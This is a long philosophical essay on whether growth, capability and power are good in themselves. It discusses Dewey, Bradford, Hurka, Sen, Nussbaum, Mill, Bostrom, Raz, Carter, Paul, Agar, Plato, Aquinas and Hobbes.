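The American philosopher John Dewey came closer to the identity claim, because he refused to say what people should grow towards. In *Education as Growth*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916), he objects to treating children as unfinished adults. He describes immaturity as a power to develop. A chick pecks accurately at food within hours of hatching, while a baby needs about six months to judge whether it can reach what it sees. But the chick is limited by the abilities it started with, while the baby learns how to learn because it has to try many combinations of movements. Adults should keep learning too, so adulthood can't be the goal of growth. Dewey concludes that there is "nothing to which growth is relative save more growth", and that education has no end beyond itself.

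In 1920 Dewey applied the idea to morality as a whole. He called growth the only moral end, and judged people by the direction they were moving in rather than how far they had got. But he distrusted any sharp division between final and instrumental value, because he thought that people neglect whatever they regard as a mere means. When someone is ill, he wrote, getting better is the final good in that situation. So he did not hold the identity claim in its simplest form.

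The obvious objection, which Dewey considers in *Experience & Education* (1938), is that people can grow in bad directions, so a theory that praises growth seems to need to say which way to grow. Dewey accepts that burglars, gangsters and corrupt politicians can all get better at what they do. But he asks whether getting better at burglary helps a person go on growing in other ways or prevents it. Growth in one area meets his standard only if it leads to continuing growth.

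Dewey leaves readers to answer the question about the burglar, but the previous chapter suggests the answer he expects. He calls an experience "miseducative" if it stops or distorts further growth. It can make someone callous, so that he responds to less, or give him an automatic skill that confines him to a routine. Dewey also mentions the spoilt child, who learns to look for situations where he gets his own way and becomes incompetent in any that demand effort. Similarly, a burglar may become better at opening locks while becoming worse at everything that depends on trust.

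Dewey's answer is better than it may look, because it criticises the burglar's development without naming a final goal. The same test applies to respectable people. An accountant who has done the same sums for thirty years and can no longer take an interest in anything else has also stopped growing.

Emerson and Ayim (1980), in *Dewey and Peirce on Curriculum and the Three R's*, criticise Dewey's answer on different grounds. Goldwin Emerson, who is mostly sympathetic to Dewey, thinks it comes close to the tautology that growth is good when it leads to growth. It may help us recognise good growth afterwards, but it doesn't tell a teacher what to aim for. Maryann Ayim doubts that crime is as limiting as Dewey assumes, because a thief can work her way up from petty theft to armed robbery and see more options at each stage. The thief can also grow intellectually, for example by systematically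 studying tax evasion.

A criminal could be even more versatile than Ayim's thief. Suppose a fraudster sells forged bonds to pensioners she never meets, and learns four languages, contract law and the chemistry of paper to do it. She has close friends and curious children, and she takes up the cello at sixty. She is never caught. By any ordinary measure she has grown more and in more directions than most honest people.

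Dewey could say that the fraudster must have become callous. Perhaps she has become callous towards pensioners, but plenty of people are indifferent to strangers and keep learning all their lives. Whether her callousness limits her own learning is a question for psychologists, and we should not need their answer to judge fraud.

Dewey could also point to what the fraudster can't share. In 1916 he proposed judging a group by how many different interests its members share and how freely they deal with outsiders. A gang of robbers does badly on both counts, since its members share little except an interest in plunder and have to keep away from everybody else. The fraudster mixes with all sorts of people, but she can't be open with her victims. She does lose some contact with others this way, but much less than a scholar who lives alone and speaks to nobody, and the scholar isn't doing anything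 wrong.

His best reply is to count other people's growth. By 1920 he was saying that the test of institutions is what they contribute to the all-round growth of every member of society. The pensioners have lost money that would have paid for travel, a course in Italian, or enough heating to think about something other than the cold. This explains why the fraud is bad in a way that the fraudster's own development can't. But "every member" expresses an ideal of equality, and nothing in the idea of growth requires that it be shared. If the proceeds paid for a good enough school, the crime could still increase total growth, as with the dictator who builds laboratories.

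Counting everyone's growth also leaves out people who have stopped growing. If a nurse frightens a patient with advanced dementia, the patient has no further development to lose, but the fear is terrible while it lasts. The main thing wrong with frightening the patient is surely what it does to the patient, though Dewey could rightly say that the nurse is also making himself callous.

Dewey could also appeal to the quality of experience. In the same chapter as the burglar, he says that democracy is preferable to autocracy because it gives more people a better quality of experience. If quality of experience matters in itself, he can object to the patient's fear directly. But he would then be relying on something besides growth, and the original objection, that we cannot judge which direction to take by growth alone, would be correct.

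According to Ralston, in *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal*, Richard Rorty thought it was a mistake to ask Dewey for a criterion of growth, because a criterion would cut the future down to the size of the present. Ralston himself thinks the request is legitimate, since teachers need to know what they are supposed to encourage. Hildreth (2011), in *What Good is Growth?*, defends Dewey for giving citizens criteria to judge practices for themselves instead of imposing ends on them from outside. Rorty has a point about ways of life that nobody has yet imagined, but fraud is old and familiar, and we can reasonably expect a theory of growth to explain what is wrong with it. Dewey's answer rules out the burglar who knows only burglary, but it doesn't rule out the fraudster unless Dewey adds a principle about how people should treat each other.

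### Is there anything good about a brilliant crime?

Even if the fraudster's life is bad on the whole, one might think that her best forgery was good in some way. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about some product, where the difficulty comes from the effort required. The product may be worthless. Standing on a summit for ten minutes does nobody much good, but climbing there can still be a valuable achievement because it exercises the climber's will and reason. Bradford includes the will among the capacities that perfectionists should care about.

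But a bank robbery can exercise the will and reason just as well. Hurka's measures in *Perfectionism* give the same result, since a robbery may take years and involve hundreds of smaller aims. So both theories seem to imply that a brilliant robbery is good in one respect, even if its evil far outweighs that good.

Some people find this plausible. Suppose two gangs steal the same amount from the same bank without hurting anyone. One spends a year digging a tunnel, and the other walks in because a guard has left the door open. The first robbery is more impressive, and audiences at heist films do not seem confused when they admire that kind of skill. But suppose two torturers cause exactly the same pain, one clumsily and the other with great skill. It is very hard to think of any respect in which the skilful torture is better, and if anything it seems worse.

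Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) helps explain why. He argues that loving what is good is itself good, and that loving what is evil for its own sake is itself evil. Loving something includes pursuing it, so a torturer who wants his victim to suffer adds a further evil to the suffering. Hurka also counts indifference to another person's pain as a vice, which covers the robber who doesn't care how frightened the bank clerk is. This is compatible with perfectionism because perfectionists can treat virtue as an intrinsic good, as Hurka notes in *Perfectionism* (2021).

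Bradford examined Hurka's view of vice in a 2013 essay, *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion*. That view alone does not settle whether a brilliant crime has any value, because adding something bad to a good thing does not remove the good. Someone could accept Hurka's view and still say that a torturer's skill has some value. To deny the skill any value, we need a stronger principle, that skill is valuable only when its aim is at least acceptable. G. E. Moore's view that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts allows such a principle.

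Both positions have awkward consequences. If evil merely outweighs skill, enough skill should outweigh a small evil. A con man who spent ten years on a magnificent scheme to cheat a rich man out of five pounds might have made the world better. If an evil aim cancels the value of skill entirely, it is hard to judge achievements with mixed results. The V-2 rocket, which German engineers built using slave labour, killed thousands of people and was also the first human-made object to reach space. It would be odd to deny that the engineering was at all impressive.

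Perhaps the difference is that we can describe the rocket engineers' skill without mentioning what the rocket was for. They solved problems about fuel and steering that would have been worth solving anyway. The same is true of the tunnel under the bank. The torturer's skill is skill at causing pain, and if we leave out the pain, there is nothing left to admire. This suggests that many crimes contain achievements of some value, while a few evil abilities have none. If so, the value of an ability depends on what it is an ability to do, and not only on how much reason and effort it takes. Bradford (2025), in *Evil Artifacts and Extrinsic Value*, discusses objects such as medieval torture devices, and a similar puzzle could arise about whether good workmanship counts in favour of a rack.

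Anyone who says that evil outweighs the value of a crime also needs an account of evil. If the good is the development of capacities, a victim's terror seems to matter only because it interrupts or damages her development. That is part of the harm, but pain also seems bad while it is happening. Bradford has worked on how perfectionists might account for ill-being, the opposite of well-being. They need such an account at least as much as a theory of achievement.

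Some perfectionists make claims only about what is good for the person concerned, and *Prudential Perfectionism* understands the view this way. They could say that the robbery was good for the robber, as a stolen meal is nourishing, but that he had no right to commit it. A perfectionist who wants a complete morality has to say more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that requires us to maximise everyone's perfection could require sacrificing people with little potential to people with a lot. If the theory instead lets people favour their own perfection, it could permit them to harm others for their own development. One remedy is to require respect for each person's capacity for perfection. Another, which John Rawls described, is to make perfection only one part of morality and balance it against other principles. Under either remedy, respect or justice protects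 the victims, rather than the aim of developing human capacities as far as possible.

### Sen and Nussbaum on which capabilities count

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned more with how to judge the way a society treats people than with what makes a life excellent. Sen argued against using economic growth as the main sign of a nation's quality of life. Nussbaum explains in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that he insisted on looking at people's capabilities, or what they can do and be.

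Sen contrasts capabilities with "functionings", the things people actually do and are. A person who is fasting and one who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the one who is fasting could eat. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes a capability as a combination of internal formation and external possibility. A woman who has never learned to read can't fully take part in political debate, even if no law stops her, and an educated woman can't take part if the police will arrest her for it.

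Perfectionists usually care most about exercising a capacity, whereas Sen and Nussbaum want governments to protect the opportunity to exercise it, partly out of respect for choice. For example, a government should make sure that people can eat, but it should not force-feed someone who is fasting. Someone could agree that respect for choice is a reason to protect opportunities and still think that opportunities are only a means to good lives.

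Sen goes further and thinks that choosing is itself part of living well, so a life can be better because the person chose it from real alternatives. This gives capabilities some final value, but he does not think that every extra option adds to it. Options matter when people have reason to value them, and three dreadful options give someone less freedom than three excellent ones. The measures of empowerment in some AI research have no such condition. Nussbaum, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), says that capabilities would be pointless if people slept all their lives and never used them, but that they also have value in themselves as areas of freedom and choice. Both therefore think that some powers have value apart from their use, but neither thinks that goodness consists in power.

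Nussbaum makes this claim within a theory of what governments owe their citizens. The theory does not rank a monk's life against a mountaineer's. In *Creating Capabilities* she declines to offer a comprehensive account of value, because citizens with different religions and philosophies should all be able to accept the same basic political principles.

Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities tells governments what to protect. Crooked Timber's *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities* (2011) names the ten she considers central. Three concern the body: staying alive, being healthy and being safe from assault. Three concern the mind: being able to imagine and think, to form emotional attachments and to plan one's own life. The rest are belonging with other people, living alongside other species, playing, and having some control over one's surroundings. In her view, governments have a duty to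 bring everybody up to a minimum level of each. Nussbaum derives the list from what human dignity requires, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, and wants countries to put it into their constitutions.

Sen has never endorsed a fixed list of this kind because he prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. Nussbaum thinks this makes his talk of freedom too vague for a theory of justice. Some freedoms limit others. If factories are free to pollute, the people living next to them are less free to breathe clean air, so a government can't simply increase freedom in general. Some freedoms are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, and others are bad. Many legal systems used to give a husband the freedom to have sex with his wife without her consent, and there is no reason to regret taking it away. Elsewhere Nussbaum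 observes that people also have a capacity for cruelty, but she leaves it off the list because she thinks people have a claim to help only in developing abilities that we judge to be valuable.

Kitcher's objection to Hurka is much weaker against Nussbaum, because she doesn't claim to have found her list by discovering what is essential to human beings. She openly relies on ethical judgements from the start. As a result, someone who rejects her idea of dignity can reject the list, and she can't appeal to a neutral description of human nature to change his mind. But a perfectionist who is asked why cruelty doesn't count as a capacity worth developing will probably need an ethical judgement too.

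The minimum levels also make her theory very different from the view that we should expand human power. A country that brings everyone up to them has done what this part of justice requires. If it then doubles what its citizens can do, it may be a better place to live, but the list does not imply that it is more just. A country that doubles most people's power by pushing a few below the minimum becomes less just, however much total power grows.

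Nussbaum regards the list as open to revision, so she could add a new capability. Suppose gene therapy let people see a colour nobody has seen. A government would have to decide whether that ability belonged on the list, like bodily health, or off it, like riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and this would be hard to judge before anyone had seen the colour.

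## The argument that new powers reveal or create new goods

If people can't tell what seeing a new colour is worth until they have seen it, the same may be true of many other powers. This suggests an argument for expanding power that does not depend on power having any final value:

1. Some goods are out of our reach, unknown to us, or not yet in existence.
2. New powers would give us some of these goods.
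3. The goods would outweigh the evils and losses that came with the same powers.
4. So the growth of power makes things better.

Few people would reject the first two premises, so most of the disagreement is about the third.

"New goods" can be newly accessible, newly discovered or newly created. The parents of a baby who can't clear ammonia already know that health is good, and gene therapy gives them access to it. Someone who came to see a fourth dimension of colour would discover a good that nobody had been able to conceive. When composers in Florence began setting whole plays to music around 1600, they arguably created a good, because before then there was no fine opera for anyone to miss.

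The claim about access is the easiest to defend, but it gives the least support for expanding power in general. If we already know which good we want, we can usually work out which powers would provide it and fund only those. The claims about learning and creation are bolder because they would give us a reason to expand powers whose benefits nobody can yet name.

### People who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or nearly all of them prefer one, and would not swap it for any amount of the other, it is the better kind. Mill thought these competent judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even when it brings more discontent. Few people would agree to become a pig in return for a lifetime of a pig's pleasures.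 A pig might disagree, but it is not a competent judge because it has experienced only its own kind of pleasure.

We might be to more capable beings what Mill's pig is to Socrates. We can't use Mill's test to find out, because it relies on people who have experienced both alternatives, and nobody has yet had the new powers. The test is much better for assessing powers that some people already have. Hardly anyone who can read would give up the ability, which is good evidence that literacy is worth having.

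Even then, someone has to decide who is competent to judge. Mill knew that some people who love noble things in youth later sink into idleness and selfishness. He replied that they have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he compared to a delicate plant that dies without nourishment. That is probably true of many of them. But if we discount every judge who comes to prefer the simpler pleasure, the verdict can never favor it.

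John Rawls gave a psychological reason to expect more capable people to find more to enjoy. According to his Aristotelian Principle, in section 65 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people enjoy exercising the abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more as those abilities grow or become more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts, for example, will usually prefer chess. Rawls suggested that complex activities are more enjoyable because they offer more variety and leave more room for invention. He added that when we watch other people do something skilful, we often want to be able to do it ourselves.

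Rawls meant this as a tendency. Learning gets harder as a skill advances, and at some point the strain outweighs the extra enjoyment. He also imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is good for him if that really is his nature. So the principle describes what human beings tend to enjoy, and does not imply that complexity is good in itself or that a very different mind would enjoy it. The principle is also about exercising an ability, so a program that solves every chess problem for its owner may leave the owner less to enjoy, even though it increases what the owner can do.

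### Bostrom's argument for posthuman lives

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends this kind of reasoning beyond the human range. He considers three general capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as appreciating music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Bostrom calls a being posthuman if it has at least one of these capacities at a level far above what any present human could reach without new technology.

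His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People already want more of each capacity. They fit airbags, pay for schools and take up meditation.
2. The people best placed to judge a high level of a capacity, because they have it, tend to want still more.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if further gains stopped being valuable exactly where the present human range ends.
4. Posthuman capacities would make possible far more kinds of life than human ones do, and it would be surprising if the small part we know already contained all the best.
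5. So some posthuman lives would probably be very good.

Bostrom describes the second step, as it applies to old age, as a version of Mill's argument, and some evidence supports this step. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which about 41% would not trade any time in their current health for a shorter life in excellent health. Another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. He admits that an irrational fear of death might distort the judgement of people close to it. He also reports a survey in which only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said yes when asked whether reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. He suspects that many people treat the first question as a game and give the answer that sounds wise. It may equally be that people have no settled view about a life so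 far from their own.

The evidence is weaker for cognition. Bostrom says, from personal observation, that gifted musicians are keener to improve than people with no ear for music. He conjectures that this would still be true if they were alone in a cell for life, with instruments but no audience or income. But he points out that they may have become so good because they wanted it unusually badly. If so, their enthusiasm is much weaker evidence of what musical ability would be worth to anyone else.

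The third step is plausible for small extensions. If extra years of health are valuable at 70 and at 90, they will probably be valuable at 110. The step is riskier for capacities, such as memory, that can have a best level. A person who remembered every insult perfectly might be worse off than one who forgot most of them, and Bostrom accepts that nobody knows how much forgetting is desirable.

He has to rely on comparisons to argue for goods we can't conceive. In *Transhumanist Values* he compares us with chimpanzees, who can't understand human ambitions or philosophy. Elsewhere he points out that small children can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. These examples show that a creature may be unaware of a good it lacks the capacity to appreciate. However, a child can ask adults, who were once children, whereas we have nobody to ask about posthuman emotions. The comparisons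 therefore make it reasonable to believe that such goods exist, but they don't show which powers would lead to them.

Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than his enthusiastic title suggests. He asks how good a posthuman life could be for the person living it, and deliberately sets aside the drawbacks and dangers of getting there and the effects on everyone else. So someone could accept his whole argument and still think we should not try to become posthuman.

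### Goods that did not exist before

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, gives the best account of how a good could be new to the world rather than merely new to us. In *The Practice of Value* (2001), he argues that some values exist only if people have at some time engaged in a practice that sustains them. His main example is opera. To understand what an opera is, we have to know something about what makes one good, such as words and music that deepen each other's meaning. If this standard is part of the form, it came into existence with the form. It would be odd, he thinks, to say that Haydn transformed the string quartet by noticing an excellence that everyone before him had missed.

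Once a value of this kind exists, it can outlast the practice. Greek tragedies are still great, though the ancient Greeks are no longer here to stage them. A practice also doesn't make something good merely because its members think it is. Raz treats the practice as necessary for certain values but never sufficient, so a whole society could devote itself to something worthless. We would explain why opera is good by describing what it does with music, drama and human feeling, rather than by pointing out that people attend it.

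Raz thinks some values need no practice, including the pleasure of a bare sensation, the beauty of a sunset and the value of people themselves. Freedom is another, because people can be free without anyone having the idea of freedom. He calls it an enabling value, since its point is to let people pursue other worthwhile things, and power seems to belong in the same group. The pleasure of seeing a new colour would also need no practice, but he thinks bare sensations are fleeting and give meaning to a life only when they become part of a culture's practices. A fourth dimension of colour might therefore matter much more once painters used it.

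This is a good argument that new goods can come into being, but it gives only modest support for expanding power, because a practice is not the same as an ability. Cinema needed new machines, but new kinds of friendship and marriage have often required only that people treat each other differently. Even for cinema, the machines were not enough, because people also had to work out how to make something good with a camera.

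The creation claim also lacks one attraction of the learning claim, the thought that we are missing something. According to Raz, a novel that nobody will ever read has a value that goes unfulfilled, but a friendship that never comes about leaves nothing unfulfilled, because there is nothing there to have the value. On this view, people in the Middle Ages were not deprived of opera. We can still say that the world is better with opera, but only by comparing opera with what people would have done instead. Raz is a pluralist who thinks that many good things can't be combined in one life or one society, and he rejects the idea that modern ways of life are superior to all earlier ones. New goods may add to the variety of good lives without making the best of them better.

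*The practice of value* (Raz 2003), which grew out of the lectures, includes replies by Bernard Williams and Christine Korsgaard, whose reply is titled *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*. She has argued elsewhere, following Kant, that things have value because rational beings choose them as ends, and that anyone who chooses in this way must treat humanity as an end too. If so, people create value more directly than Raz allows, since an individual's choice can do it without a shared practice. But they can't make just anything good, because a practice that treated people as raw material would undermine the value of humanity, the only possible source of its own value.

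Before writing his reply, *Relativism, History, and the Existence of Values*, Williams had argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that there is little point in calling a distant way of life, such as a medieval samurai's, better or worse than ours when we could not possibly live it. Applied to the future, this argument is a problem for anyone who says that the goods of the distant future will be greater than ours. A future life we could not live may contain goods, but it is not clear what we mean by ranking them above our own.

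### The value of options nobody has tried

Perhaps we don't need to know what the new goods are. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter argues that freedom has value of its own, partly because we do not know which options will turn out to be good. People often want money before they know what they will spend it on, and they can want options for the same reason. Friedrich Hayek had defended free societies with a similar argument. In a passage that the free-market foundation FEE has republished, he describes the institutions of freedom as adaptations to human ignorance and recommends giving as many opportunities as possible to individuals whom nobody can identify in advance.

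Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka reply that people care only about specific freedoms, such as the freedom to worship, to speak and to leave the country, and that talk of having more freedom overall adds nothing. An example from Charles Taylor supports them. Communist Albania banned religion but had very few traffic lights. If we counted only the number of acts each government prevented, London might be less free than Albania, because its traffic lights stopped so many people so often. Most of us would conclude that some freedoms matter far more than others.

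In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), Carter replies that Dworkin and Kymlicka consider only measures that weight each option by its value. Such a measure makes overall freedom redundant, because the values of the options already determine the result. Carter thinks we should measure how much action is open to a person, and then say that freedom matters both for its amount and for what it contains.

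*The importance of liberty is not in its value* tests this with examples. Vasilij and Rose are both happy communists, but Vasilij lives in Soviet Moscow and has no alternative, while Rose lives in New York and has plenty. Many people think Rose has the better life, and Carter can explain why. In another example, Ludwig's family sat him at a piano before he was old enough to choose, and he has had a rich life in music. Wolfgang has drifted freely from one failure to the next, and his life does not seem better for being freer. And if every extra option adds some value, then enough worthless options would be better than a few good ones. Carter can say that Ludwig's music outweighs Wolfgang's freedom, since he counts both kinds of value, but he still has to limit how much value worthless options can add in total. Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, raises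 a further difficulty for the idea that choice is valuable for its own sake.

These examples do not weaken the argument from ignorance, because in them we know which options are worthless, and the argument is about cases where we don't. It gives options instrumental value, like lottery tickets. But how much an untried option is worth depends on what happens if it goes badly. Someone who dislikes an unfamiliar dish can order something else next time, but releasing an unfamiliar organism may be impossible to undo and may leave everyone with fewer options than before. So ignorance is a good reason to have more options that people can try and then abandon, but a poor reason to acquire the ability to do something irreversible.

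### New evils

Almost everything people say about new goods is also true of new evils. A person who could live for a thousand years could spend those years in prison. Raz observes that the practices that create friendship also create disloyalty and betrayal. Mill thought that a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and can probably suffer more acutely. Bostrom says that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are.

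The objection is particularly damaging to the argument from the number of possible lives. Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land must contain great riches. It very likely does, but it is also likely to contain deserts, diseases and hostile armies, and its size is no reason to expect more of one than the other. Even equal numbers of good and bad lives would not be enough to support the argument, because most people would refuse an hour of the worst pain they could feel in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure.

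The best reply is that people choose among the things a new power offers, and they can keep what turns out well and drop what doesn't. Bostrom notes, for example, that a person could have the capacity for very long life and still decide to die at 80. If people select in this way, good possibilities can become real much more often than bad ones, even if both are equally common.

This reply is convincing when the person who chooses also bears the result, but much less so when the harm falls on somebody else. A betrayed friend does not choose the betrayal, and nobody chooses to catch a disease from a laboratory. Other people can protect themselves through laws and agreements, and how well they have done so is a historical question. But if new powers are good because people will choose the good uses and prevent the bad ones, then their value depends on those choices and not on the growth of power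 alone.

### A judge who has changed

L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you have a single chance to become a vampire, and you can't know what it is like until you have done it. All your friends who have tried it say that it is marvellous. But becoming a vampire also changes what a person cares about. Friends who used to be vegetarians might now enjoy blood, so it is unclear whether you should trust them.

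Mill would count people who have gained new powers as competent judges, since they have lived both lives. But the change might have made them approve of their new lives, whatever those lives were like. If a drug made people love counting grass, its users would tell us that we were missing something wonderful, but their satisfaction would be very little evidence that counting grass is good.

Bostrom gives an example that could support either side. Many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives well worth living. He concludes that people with experience are better judges, and he cites research suggesting that the views differ because healthy people fail to foresee how far patients adapt. Adaptation is also the reason to distrust what Paul's vampires say about their lives, yet it would be wrong to dismiss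 what people with paraplegia report. They can tell us what makes their lives good, such as friends, work and jokes, which anyone can recognise.

So the judge's reasons matter more than the judge's approval. A woman who has learned to follow the inner voices of a string quartet can point to what she hears and teach a friend to hear it. She still enjoys a simple tune, so she has gained something without losing her old point of view. A person on the grass drug can say only that counting is marvellous. Bostrom lists conditions under which someone could become posthuman and remain the same person. For example, the change would be gradual and freely chosen at each step, and it would leave old abilities, memories and relationships in place. He offers these as conditions for survival, but they would also make the person a more trustworthy judge.

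The more unfamiliar a good is, however, the harder it is to explain in terms we already understand. A wonderful experience with no connection to anything in human life would fail this test, even if it were real. Paul suggests that when we can't know what a new life will be like, we can choose it to find out, and value the revelation whether or not it is pleasant. That may well be a good reason for an adventurous person to become a vampire, but it doesn't show that being a vampire is good, and it wouldn't entitle her to turn other people into vampires.

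### Goods for somebody else

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that posthuman lives may not be good for us, even if they are full of goods. He thinks that what is valuable for human beings depends partly on their being human, so a larger increase in a capacity can be worth less to us than a smaller one. In one of his examples, a marathon is interesting partly because spectators can imagine themselves in the runners' place. A radically modified runner might finish in a few minutes, which would be a far greater performance by one measure, but it would mean less to spectators, just as they don't much care that a motorcycle is faster than any runner.

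Bostrom considers a similar objection about plants, that it would do a clover no good to become a rhododendron. A thriving clover is already doing as well as a clover can, and it would probably cease to exist if it became something else. His best reply is that human beings already change enormously when they grow up. A baby can't appreciate a novel or a love affair, and adults remember almost nothing of being babies, but we think it is a misfortune when a child fails to develop. If people normally matured into posthumans, he says, we would feel the same about anyone who didn't.

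This is a strong reply to the claim that a being can't benefit from goods it is unable to appreciate beforehand. It is less convincing for an adult, who, unlike a baby, may have a marriage or career to leave behind. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs whose deepest commitment is to his wife, who very much wants him not to become posthuman. Bostrom agrees that the change could be bad for Mr Bloggs on the whole, but he thinks that such cases are exceptional and that most commitments would survive. That seems right for a longer life in good health, but it is harder to believe of a mind that found its old friends' conversation as simple as we find a toddler's.

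Gradual change helps with this, because people at each stage might recognise the next as an improvement. But the end result could still be one that nobody at the beginning would have wanted. Agar's objection does not apply to beings who have been posthuman from the start, since they would have no human life to lose. Their goods could be real goods for them. How much those goods should count against ours depends on the moral standing of these beings, which the discovery claim does not settle.

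### Growth as such, or growth that someone guides

Bostrom concludes that some posthuman lives would be very good, so we might aim for those in particular. This is a reason to seek certain powers and use them carefully, but it does not follow that any increase in power is good. If the sage in the valley is right about the riches beyond the ridge, the villagers have a reason to explore, but not to send everyone over the ridge without knowing what is there. They would do better to send a few volunteers who can come back and describe what they found.

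One worry about guidance is that if we can't know the new goods in advance, whoever guides us will judge by the goods we already have, and may forbid the new ones. But people can guide a search without knowing what they will find, as long as they can compare results, listen to those who have tried something, and stop. Too precise a goal can even be a handicap. Raz remarks that people have often abandoned familiar values for a vision of something better. He thinks new goods take shape slowly, through many repeated actions, and usually differ from the vision that inspired them.

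How much guidance a power needs therefore depends on who would suffer from a mistake and whether anyone could undo it. If a few adults want to try a therapy that might show them a new colour, and they can stop if it makes them miserable, they should not have to prove first that the colour is worth seeing. The ability to design a new epidemic may also lead to unforeseeable discoveries, but the first mistake could kill people who would never have agreed to the risk, and the hope of unknown goods does not justify exposing them to it.

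## The view that power is only a means, good or bad by its use

If a new power does little good until people guide it, perhaps all of its value comes from how they use it. The neutrality claim is that the value of every power comes entirely from its use. Plato argued for something close to this in the fourth century BC, although in his most famous argument about power he reached the stranger conclusion that tyrants have hardly any.

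### Plato on tyrants and fools

The argument is in Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, 1925). Polus, a young enthusiast for rhetoric, thinks orators have great power because, like tyrants, they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants have less power than anyone else in their cities.

Socrates first gets Polus to agree that power is good for the person who has it. Then he distinguishes doing what one thinks best from doing what one wishes. A patient who takes a painful medicine wishes for health, not the medicine, and a merchant who makes a dangerous voyage wishes for the profit. Socrates thinks that in all action people wish for the good they expect from the act, and that acts such as walking or sailing are neither good nor bad in themselves. So if a tyrant has a man killed expecting to benefit, but ends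 up worse off, the tyrant has done what he thought best without doing what he wished. His ability to kill has done him no good, so by Polus's own admission it is not great power.

Polus still thinks that anyone would envy the tyrant. Socrates asks him to imagine a man with a dagger under his arm who boasts that he can kill anybody in a crowded market. By that standard, Socrates says, everyone has great power, since anyone can set fire to the docks. Polus agrees that this isn't great power, because the city would punish the man. Socrates replies that Polus now accepts his view that doing as one likes is great power only when it benefits the person who does it.

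This argument makes goodness part of the meaning of "power". If we use the word as Socrates does, power is trivially good for its holder, but we can't tell whether an ability is a power until we know whether it benefits the person who has it. The definition therefore can't help anyone decide which abilities to expand. It is also easy to switch between this meaning and the ordinary one without noticing. For example, someone might argue that power is good and gene editing gives us power, so gene editing is good. The first premise uses Socrates's meaning, but the second uses the ordinary one.

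Polus could have withdrawn his admission and said that a tyrant has enormous power in the ordinary sense, and that this power may make him miserable. That reply would have been very close to the neutrality claim, and it seems to describe tyrants better than calling them weak does.

The argument also leaves out harm to the tyrant's victims, unless it harms the tyrant too. Polus mentions Archelaus, who murdered his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother and became king of Macedonia. Socrates says that Archelaus must be wretched if he is unjust, because doing wrong is the greatest evil for the person who does it. Readers who doubt this will think that some murderers benefit from murder. Such a murderer has great power even in Socrates's sense, but his power is still bad for the people he kills.

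Plato comes closer to the neutrality claim in the *Euthydemus* (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924). Socrates argues that people gain from their advantages only if they use them rightly, just as a carpenter gains nothing from tools and wood if he never builds anything. Using something badly is worse than leaving it alone. A fool who is poor and weak does less than a fool who is rich and strong, so he makes fewer mistakes and is less miserable. Socrates even thinks that a foolish coward harms himself less than a foolish brave man. He concludes that wealth and strength are worth nothing in themselves, since they are greater evils than poverty and weakness when ignorance guides them and greater goods when wisdom does.

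Socrates applies the same reasoning in Plato's *Meno* to health, strength, beauty and wealth, and then to qualities of mind. He says in Lamb's translation (1924) that courage without sense is just boldness and can hurt the person who has it, and that intelligence can too. He makes an exception only for wisdom, because it guides the use of everything else.

### Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, answers no in *Whether man's happiness consists in power?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, for two main reasons. Power is a starting point for action, whereas happiness is its final end. Power also can't be a person's complete good, as happiness is, because it can lead to good or evil. He adds that both good and bad people can have power, that a powerful person may still lack health or wisdom, and that power often depends on luck. He also quotes Boethius,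 who asked whether a man is really powerful if he fears his attendants even more than they fear him.

These are good reasons to reject the identity claim, but power could have final value without being the complete good. Aquinas allows that some happiness might consist in using power well. If so, power is part of something with final value, as a slow movement is part of a performance, and not just a means to it, as a violin is.

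Aquinas makes an exception only for God, whose power is his goodness and who therefore cannot use it badly. So people who want to become like God in power have to become like him in goodness too. Greater power might always be better for a being that could not misuse it, but only because that being was already good.

Thomas Hobbes avoided the difficulty in the *Gorgias* by defining power without assuming that it benefits anyone. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he says that a man's power is "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". An apparent good is whatever the man takes to be good, so Archelaus has power even if the throne makes him wretched. Hobbes counts strength, eloquence, friends and money as power, and even a reputation for power, since people who need protection will follow anyone who seems able to give it. He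 thinks people honour power whether or not its holder is just, as when the ancients praised Jupiter for his adulteries and Mercury for his thefts.

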